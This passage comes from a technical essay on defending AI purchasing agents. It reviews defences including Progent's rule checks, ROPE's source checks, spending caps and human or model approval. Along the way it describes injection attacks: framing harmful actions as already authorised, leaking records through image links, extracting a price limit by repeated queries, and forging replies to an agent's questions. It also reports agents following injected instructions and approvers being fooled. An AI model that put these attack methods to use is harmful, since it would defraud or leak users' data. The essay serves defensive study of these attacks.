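CaMeL limits the agent to a permitted set of actions by fixing its plan in advance (control-flow integrity). *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible system that lets the agent choose its steps and checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments. For the sensor purchase, a rule could allow an order if the seller is one of two named suppliers, the quantity is at most 500 and the total is at most $6,000. The software refuses any call that no rule allows, so it would block an email sending the company's contracts to an outsider.

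A model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside content. It can propose changes as the agent learns more, which gives an attacker an opening. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ only removes permissions, or leaves them as they were, if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The software adopts P′ automatically if it allows no new calls. Otherwise, P′ needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can shrink but not grow. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, determines whether P′ allows new calls, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

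With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. But in these tests the approver accepted every request for new permissions, to imitate a careless user, so nothing else would have stopped an attacker who persuaded the rule-writing model. The low rates therefore show that the model usually wrote good rules, but they don't test the approval step. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates asked for new permissions, so the reviewer would have had little to do on those tasks.

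The protection depends on how good the rules are. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that injected text may lead the mechanism that updates the rules to relax them.

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the rule writer. They ran eight tasks from each of three settings, three times each. They also wrote an adapted attack, which described the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised, so that the rule writer might permit it. The table's figures are percentages, and the last two columns give the tasks completed under the standard attack.

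| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent and adapted attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

The adapted attack did no better than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to follow it, so the result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Progent did not reduce the number of banking tasks completed, but it halved the number completed in the workspace setting. It prevented no attacks there, because none succeeded even without it. The protected agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

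Neither study tested harm done through permitted actions. Shi and colleagues exclude any attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. Their example is an attacker who gets an agent to favour the attacker's product among several valid options, which is what the sensor seller wants. Narisetty and colleagues didn't run an attack confined to authorised tools, and they name it as their next study. The 1.0% and 4.2% figures therefore don't measure how often a protected agent would accept a bad offer.

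### Payments to trusted accounts

An agent with permission to pay a supplier can still send the money to the wrong account. An attacker might alter the account number on a genuine invoice, for example. ROPE, which checks where an action's sensitive arguments came from, addresses this problem. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, have the software accept a payee only if the exact text appears in a source that the task allows. There are three possible sources:

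- the user's request or the user's own account details
- content from a sender whom the user named and the platform has authenticated
- the user's own records, such as past transactions

A model decides which sources may supply each argument, using only trusted input. Ordinary code then compares the argument's text with those sources. Rewording an injection may change what the agent tries to do, but it can't change whether the code accepts a given account number.

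A value that appears only in content an attacker can write will not reach an argument protected in this way if three conditions hold: the platform correctly identifies who wrote each item, the developers have listed every tool and argument that could do harm, and the trusted records stay free of values from untrusted content. The third condition is difficult to meet because the agent may write to those records itself. For example, the seller might ask the agent to update its bank details in the supplier directory. If the agent does so and the payment check treats the directory as trusted, next week's payment goes to whatever account the seller supplied. ROPE prevents this by checking a value when the agent writes it into a record, at least as strictly as the later check on the payment.

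In tests on AgentDyn's 60 open-ended tasks with four models, 0.2–0.3% of the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against ROPE. GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of the tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without it. The results depend on which model assigns the sources. Claude Opus 4.8 relaxed only two of the default rules across the 60 tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash relaxed 67 and attack success rose to 5.8%. When no default rule could be relaxed, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 15.0–18.3% of the tasks with the cheaper models.

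Checking the source can also block a legitimate payment. In one task, the user asks the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The payee's account number appears only in the bill, in a part that an attacker could have written, so ROPE refuses the payment. In tests without an attack, ROPE blocked at least one call in 96 of the failed tasks, and 83 of those tasks involved a legitimate value that appeared only in untrusted content.

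The new sensor seller's account number would probably appear only in the seller's own message. If the user has named the seller and the platform can authenticate the message, ROPE can accept the number. The check then stops a third party from diverting the payment, but it doesn't protect against the seller, who receives the money as intended. If the user asked only for the cheapest sensors without naming a seller, ROPE would block payment to all unknown sellers, including honest ones.

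Some harm through permitted actions did appear in ROPE's tests. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 of the fixed attacks that succeeded across the two benchmarks:

- In 23 cases, the agent recommended a hotel that the attacker was promoting. This involved no tool call, so ROPE had nothing to check.
- In 21 cases, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted destination, such as a phishing link to a colleague whom the user had named.
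- In 7 cases, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to content that an attacker could write.

ROPE's guarantee doesn't cover any of these cases, so they don't contradict it. The hotel cases are the closest to the sensor purchase, because the attacker changed which option the agent favoured. But the attacks used injected instructions, so they don't measure how often ordinary sales talk would have the same effect.

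ROPE also can't check the source of a number that the agent computes. A total of $5,200 may not appear in any message, even if the price and quantity do, so developers need caps on amounts.

### Caps on price, quantity and total

The user's request sets a maximum price of $12 per sensor, a quantity of 500 and a total of $6,000. With only the price cap, the agent could order 5,000 sensors for $60,000. With only the quantity cap, it could pay $100 per sensor, or $50,000 in total. The total cap limits spending, but with only that cap, the agent could order 100 sensors at $60 each.

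The price and quantity caps keep the total within $6,000 only if the seller adds no other charges. With a $600 handling fee, 500 sensors at $12 each would cost $6,600. The code should therefore check the full amount before it leaves the account. Progent's rules can compare an argument with a fixed number but cannot multiply, so the ordering tool would have to take the total as a separate argument.

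Now suppose that the agent pays P dollars and that s of the 500 sensors work. The user replaces the others from the known supplier at $11 each. Compared with buying all 500 from that supplier for $5,500, the user's loss is

P + 11(500 − s) − 5,500 = P − 11s

| Working sensors | Loss if the agent pays the full $6,000 | Loss if the agent pays $5,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $500 | −$300 (a saving) |
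| 250 | $3,250 | $2,450 |
| 0 | $6,000 | $5,200 |

All three caps hold in every row. The user overpays by at most $500 if the sensors are sound, but loses up to $6,000 if they are useless. The caps bound P but don't affect s, so they limit the money paid but not the value received. Lowering the price cap to $11 would prevent overpayment for sound sensors, but would reduce the largest loss by only a twelfth, to $5,500.

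The $6,000 bound covers only the purchase itself. If the company builds faulty sensors into its products and has to recall them, the damage could be far greater, and a cap on the payment would not limit it.

A lower quantity cap for new sellers reduces the loss from a mistake. If the agent may buy only 50 sensors from a new seller, the largest loss is $600. But a genuine offer at $10.40 then saves $30 instead of $300. The possible gain and loss shrink together, so the offer is still worth taking only if the chance of worthless sensors is below about 5.5%. A small order also lets the user test the batch before buying more, although a fraudster could send 50 good sensors first.

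### Repeated deals

A cap on each order doesn't limit the number of orders. If the agent places n orders at the $6,000 cap and every seller is dishonest, the user loses n × $6,000. This can happen quickly, because a message that worked once will probably work again. If the agent places one order a day at the cap and deliveries take 14 days, it will have committed $84,000 before the first delivery arrives.

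A cumulative budget fixes this. The code keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would take it above a limit B, so the most the user can lose is

min(n × $6,000, B)

A monthly budget of $12,000 for purchases from new sellers limits the user's losses on those purchases to that amount. The budget has to cover all new sellers together, because one seller can trade under several names. The code must also set the money aside before it releases an order, since two orders placed at the same moment might otherwise both pass and together exceed the budget.

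Rules that check one call at a time can't limit total spending. The conditions in a Progent rule refer only to the arguments of the current call, so a rule that allows one $6,000 order would also allow twenty. The model that writes the rules could withdraw the permission after the first order, but the protection would then depend on the model doing so. A separate prepaid account is simpler, because the agent can't spend more than the account holds.

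A fixed budget eventually blocks good offers as well as bad ones. The company could instead limit the money tied up in uninspected goods, and free up that money when a batch passes inspection. With a limit of $6,000, the agent could place one full order with a stranger every 14 days. If a genuine offer at $10.40 arrived every day, the agent would miss 13 of them in that time, losing $3,900 in savings. The limit is more likely to be worth that loss if many of the sellers are dishonest.

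### Unrelated data

The seller doesn't need to see the company's other contracts, so in principle the agent can keep them secret whatever the seller writes. In practice, developers often overlook a route by which data can leave. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) analysed OpenClaw, a personal assistant, as used by a developer who runs a booking platform. In their scenario, a customer hides instructions in a support email to make the agent look up other customers' records and send them out.

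Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access closes one route for leaking records, but the agent's email tool runs outside the sandbox. The agent can also put the records into the web address of an image in a chat message, and the chat program sends them out automatically when it tries to load the image. Van hamme and colleagues rated the risk as very high with or without the sandbox. It fell to moderate only when they added a list of permitted email recipients and software that removes or rewrites suspicious links. These ratings are expert judgements, and the researchers didn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

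A list of permitted recipients is less useful in the sensor purchase, because the seller has to be on it. The seller could mislead the agent into pasting a contract into an ordinary reply. It is safer if the agent that talks to sellers cannot read the contracts.

### What the agent's answers reveal

The decision depends on the highest acceptable price, so developers can't remove it from the system in this way, but they can keep it from the model. Code compares each offer with the limit and returns to the model only whether the offer passed. The seller can't persuade the model to state the figure, but can still work it out from the answers to its offers.

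Suppose the code accepts any price up to $10.99, just under the known supplier's quote. The seller knows only that the limit is a whole number of cents between $0.01 and $12, which leaves 1,200 possibilities. It asks whether the buyer would pay $6.01. The answer is yes, which rules out half of them. It then asks about $9.01 (yes), $10.51 (yes) and $11.26 (no). After four questions, the limit must lie between $10.51 and $11.25, and six more questions identify it exactly. Since

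2¹⁰ = 1,024 < 1,200 ≤ 2,048 = 2¹¹

eleven questions are always enough, whatever the limit is.

A seller that would have offered $10.40 can now ask for $10.99 and earn $295 more. It can also guess that a competitor has quoted $11. The caps still keep the price within the user's limit, but because of the leak the user can lose nearly all of the saving that made the new seller worth considering.

The seller can easily search for the agent's limit because a yes doesn't commit either side. If the agent answers only firm offers, and a yes completes the sale, the seller can't keep asking after a yes, so it has to start high and come down. With k questions, the seller can distinguish up to 2ᵏ price ranges if the answers are non-binding, but only k + 1 if they are binding. With five questions, that is 32 ranges compared with six. To find the $10.99 limit by coming down from $12 one cent at a time,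 the seller would need 102 offers. The drawback is that neither side can explore terms before committing. A seller may be unwilling to commit to a price before it knows the delivery date, and the agent can't ask what a longer warranty would cost without risking a purchase.

Limiting each seller to two or three offers also slows the search, but it loses any deal that would have needed one more round. A seller with several identities can get around the limit, and sellers can share what they have learned.

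Randomness can also hide the true limit. The code should draw one working limit for the whole purchase, say from the 50 whole-cent values between $10.50 and $10.99. If it added a new random amount before each answer, the seller could repeat a question and learn about the true limit from how often the answer was yes. With a single working limit, a seller that finds it and charges it will receive $10.745 on average, so the user saves about $127 instead of $5, assuming the seller can afford to go that low. But an offer of $10.80, which would save the user $100, now fails 60% of the time.

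All of these remedies reduce the leak but don't eliminate it, because the answers of an agent that acts on its limit must depend on that limit.

### Hard limits against hostile buyers

In *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), Shi, Mo and colleagues, a separate group from Progent's developers, tested hard limits in price negotiations. The limits protected the seller's agent, rather than the buyer's as in the sensor purchase. The agent opened at $180 and had a floor of $90, while the buyer could pay up to $120. A language model generated 50 hostile buyers. Some invented personal crises or threatened public shaming to get a price below the floor. Others asked for the seller's bank details, injected instructions, refused to say what they wanted or wasted time.

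The control layer checks each action before it takes effect. It can approve the action, block it, refer it to someone with more authority or change it. If the agent offers to sell at $85, for example, the code changes the offer to $90.

With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the agent broke at least one rule in 88% of the negotiations without the layer and in none with it. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal with no violations rose from 12% to 96% with the layer. In a separate run, the researchers compared the full layer with simpler controls.

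| Control | Negotiations with a violation (%) | Deals reached without a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 6 |
| Rules stated in the prompt | 98 | 2 |
| Price floor only | 42 | 50 |
| Check every action and block violations | 0 | 62 |
| Full layer, which also replaces blocked actions | 0 | 94 |

Telling the model the rules was useless against these buyers. Enforcing only the price floor left many violations, presumably because some buyers wanted bank details or refunds rather than a lower price. Blocking every violation was safe, but more than a third of the negotiations then ended without a deal. The layer recovered most of these by replacing the blocked offer with a permitted one.

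The score of zero is less impressive than it looks, since the layer enforces much the same rules that the test uses to count violations. It is also unclear whether the seller was better off. For a deal at price P after N rounds, the seller's reward was

max(0, P − 90) − 0.1N

The average reward fell from 26.95 without the layer to 18.39 with it. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to the removal of inflated rewards. But the reward formula gives a $60 sale the same score as a $90 sale, which hides the losses on the unprotected agent's worst deals. So the two averages can't settle the question.

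The count of violations also leaves out harm done through permitted actions. A sale at $90 to a buyer who would have paid $120 costs the seller $30 and breaks no rule. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a buyer could work out the floor and hold its offers there, but they didn't test this. Their method of replacing offers makes the floor easy to find. A buyer that talks the agent down to $85 receives an offer of $90 instead, and if the same thing happens at $80, the buyer has found the floor without a long series of yes-or-no questions. The scoring rule for the sensors reveals its threshold in a similar way. Countering at a price lower than the real limit would reveal less, but some sellers who could have met that limit would leave.

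## Referring the decision to a person or a second model

Hard limits restrict how much the user can lose on the sensors, but they don't determine whether the agent should take the offer. Developers often leave that decision to the user. When a policy blocks an action that the task needs, CaMeL and RTBAS stop and prompt the user to approve or reject it.

In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks an agent to look up a cake recipe and buy any special ingredients. The recipe comes from an untrusted website, but it has to determine what the agent buys. RTBAS estimates which parts of the conversation the next tool call depends on, combines their labels, and hides any text whose label is more restrictive than the combined label. If the policy allows a call with that label, RTBAS runs it. Otherwise, it asks the user and waits for an answer.

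In tests on AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policies. But the researchers skipped all the calls that would have needed approval, so the result doesn't show how well users would have answered. Much of the agent's usefulness also depends on those answers. In a separate test on 37 tasks, many involving private data, one version of RTBAS completed 40% of the tasks if the user refused every request and 83% if the user approved every request.

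### What the request shows

The agent could put the sensor purchase to the user in three ways.

| What the user sees | What the seller can influence | What the user may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's full message | Every word, including the remarks about other buyers and the purchasing department | Facts that the seller left out |
| A model's summary | The claims in it and their emphasis, or the whole text if a hidden instruction misleads the model | Anything the model left out or got wrong |
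| The action only: seller, quantity, total and delivery date | The values, such as the price, but not the wording or the choice of fields | Reasons to doubt the seller |

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compared an agent's description of an action with a card that ordinary code builds from the actual tool call. They used 15 language models as approvers and assumed that an attacker controlled the agent. The models refused 30% of the harmful actions when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. The models also refused 16% of harmless actions shown on the card, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text where a report should have been.

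A card can also show too little. Payment systems often display only the payee and the amount. That display hid details such as an email's text or an extra recipient, so a simulated human approver let through 20% of attacks with it, compared with 6% with the full card.

These attacks all made the agent do something the user had not asked for. In the sensor purchase, a card reading "500 sensors, $5,200, new seller" would be accurate even if the sensors were worthless. Kodathala and colleagues exclude this case from their threat model, since a person can still approve a harmful action that the card describes accurately.

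A better card for this purchase would add facts from sources the seller can't write to. It could show that the company has never bought from this seller, that the purchasing department has no record of an approval, and that nobody has tested the sensors. The user would then know which of the seller's claims remain unconfirmed.

### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention.

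The website Hyrax reports figures from Anthropic that measure this more directly. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier that reviewed the same commands blocked 89%, and its rate didn't fall. Anthropic published these figures while arguing for automatic review, so independent tests would be useful.

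People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the time they had completed 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some may have switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble.

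Sending people fewer requests doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each participant worked under one of three systems.

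| How permissions worked | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 40.3 |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest | 10.0 | 46.1 |
| The person sets "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 66.8 |

A person who sets a rule to "ask" only postpones the decision. Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt as much in control as the other participants did. The comparison between groups is imperfect because this group's figure covers only actions they had chosen to be asked about. Some approvals may have been sensible, and no real money was at stake.

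Even an attentive reader can misjudge an approval request because of how it is worded. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear.

Yan's participants read accurate descriptions, and Kodathala and colleagues tested no people, so neither study measured how often people believe a lie in an approval request. The evidence that people miss dangerous actions is therefore stronger than the evidence about how a seller's false claims would affect them.

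### Asking can open another route for attack

An attacker may be able to tamper with the answer the agent receives. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ASPI* by removing one necessary detail, such as a recipient or a date, from AgentDojo's tasks so that the agent had to ask for it. They placed the attacker's instruction in the reply, next to the correct answer, and compared the results with those for the same instruction in ordinary tool output. The full benchmark has 728 pairs of tasks and attacks.

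| Model | Attack success, instruction in tool output (%) | Attack success, instruction in the reply (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.8 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2 | 35.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1 | 63.1 |

Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero in both conditions, so not every model has this weakness. For most of the ten models, though, a good score on ordinary injections did not reliably predict how they handled a reply they had requested.

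The conditions differed both in whether the agent was waiting for information and in which channel carried the instruction. To separate these effects, Sehwag and colleagues also placed the instruction in ordinary tool output after the agent had asked its question. Attack success then rose by only 2.3 to 5.0 percentage points for the Gemini models and fell for some others, so the reply channel accounts for most of the increase. The agents usually asked sensible questions but then treated the whole reply as part of the task.

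Filters that removed suspicious passages from the reply lowered attack success on Gemini 3 Flash only from 35.7% to 27.0%, and filters that restricted the available tools lowered it only to 23.9%.

The attack works only if someone other than the user can write in the reply. For example, if the sensor agent asked about the purchasing department's approval in an email thread that included the seller, the seller could forge an answer. Kodathala and colleagues describe a similar failure from the red-team study *Agents of Chaos*. Two agents rightly distrusted a message, then checked it by asking the possibly compromised account to confirm its own identity.

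Developers can avoid this by sending the question through an authenticated channel that outsiders can't write to, and by accepting only a fixed answer such as "approve" or "decline". Software can then apply the answer without passing any text to the agent's model. The approval should also cover only the order on the card, so nobody can use it for a different one. European payment rules similarly tie a customer's authentication code to the amount and payee the customer saw.

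### A second model as judge

A second model doesn't tire, and it costs much less than a person's time. The classifier in Anthropic's tests far outperformed the human testers. Willison quotes another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. An automatic reviewer checked the actions of three Claude models, and none of 720 injection attempts against them succeeded. He writes that he would love to believe Anthropic has solved the problem.

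These results are good evidence for using a model to review commands, but they may not extend to an offer of worthless sensors, which, unlike most dangerous commands, may contain no evidence of the problem. Narisetty and colleagues also point out that a model that screens for injections can itself be manipulated by one.

Using several judges seems an obvious improvement. Suppose worthless offers deceive each of three judges 20% of the time. If the judges err independently, the chance that at least two are deceived is

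3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three judges err independently, a majority vote cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. If the same worthless offers deceive all three, the rate stays at 20%. If 15% of worthless offers deceive every judge and the remaining errors are independent, the majority accepts 15.8% of them, and more than 90% of those errors come from the offers that deceive everyone.

The value of the vote also depends on how many genuine offers it rejects. The next table assumes that each judge refuses 10% of genuine offers and that one offer in five is worthless. As before, a genuine offer saves $300 and a worthless one costs $5,200.

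| Rule for accepting | Worthless offers accepted | Genuine offers refused | Average result per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge approves | 20.0% | 10.0% | +$8 |
| Two of three approve, independent errors | 10.4% | 2.8% | +$125 |
| All three approve, independent errors | 0.8% | 27.1% | +$167 |
| Either vote, if the judges always err together | 20.0% | 10.0% | +$8 |

Requiring all three judges to agree gives the best result when their errors are independent, even though it refuses more than a quarter of the genuine offers. The second and third judges add nothing if all three make the same errors.

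Kodathala and colleagues' experiment shows that judges can all make the same error. In one case, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added an outside recipient. All 15 models, from nine vendors, approved the action when they saw only the agent's description but refused it when they saw the card. For three kinds of attack, no model objected to the description, because it contained no sign of the attack. When the description repeated a clue, a lookalike web address, the models refused 96% of the time.

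A vote among those models would not have helped without the card. Choosing models from different companies can reduce errors of interpretation, but it can't supply a fact that all of them lack. A seller can also revise a message until it works on one model and expect it to work on others, as the emails in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests often did. The independent model that Foerster and colleagues added to their computer-use agent still missed half of the fake cookie notices.

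*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tested models in the approver's role more directly, by having one agent try to get another to approve a request. In one setting, the second agent approved 48% of requests that came with a false claim and 16% of those without one. In another, the rates were 48% and 44%. The first agent chose when to lie, so the false claims may not explain all of the difference in approval rates within each setting. But the contrast between the settings suggests that a judge's resistance to false claims in one kind of decision is a poor predictor of its resistance in another.

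### When referral helps

Referral improves the decision if the approver has information, authority or attention that the agent lacks. A buyer in the purchasing department can find out whether the department approved the terms and may know the seller's reputation. A manager has the authority to risk $5,200 to save $300. Someone who handles one such offer a week can spend half an hour on it.

If the approver has none of these, referring the decision only repeats the same judgement on the same evidence. Neither a user nor a second model can tell a true claim from an identical false one, although the user may be better at estimating how many sellers who make that claim are honest.

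Some decisions strongly justify asking a person. If 95% of messages like the seller's are true, a conclusive check is worth up to $260, as calculated earlier. A ten-minute call to the manufacturer might establish whether the seller is an authorised distributor for a small fraction of that amount. For an order of five sensors, the same check would be worth at most $2.60, so the agent should use the known supplier.

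A clear threshold keeps approval requests rare. The company could require approval for any first order above $1,000 from a new seller and let the agent reorder from known suppliers within its caps. Hyrax's figures offer some support for asking about fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only about 3% of its individual requests. They evidently don't approve plans by reflex, though they may reject them for many reasons besides danger.

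The company also has to stop sellers from flooding the approver with offers. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, repeated requests won approval 45% to 60% of the time even when their number was limited. The simulated approver's fatigue was an assumption, so these rates don't predict how real people would behave. A sensible precaution is to refer each new seller to the approver once and refuse that seller's later offers unless the facts on the card change.

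The agent also needs a default for when nobody answers. It should order from the known supplier, so that the seller can't get the order by setting a deadline that passes before anyone replies.
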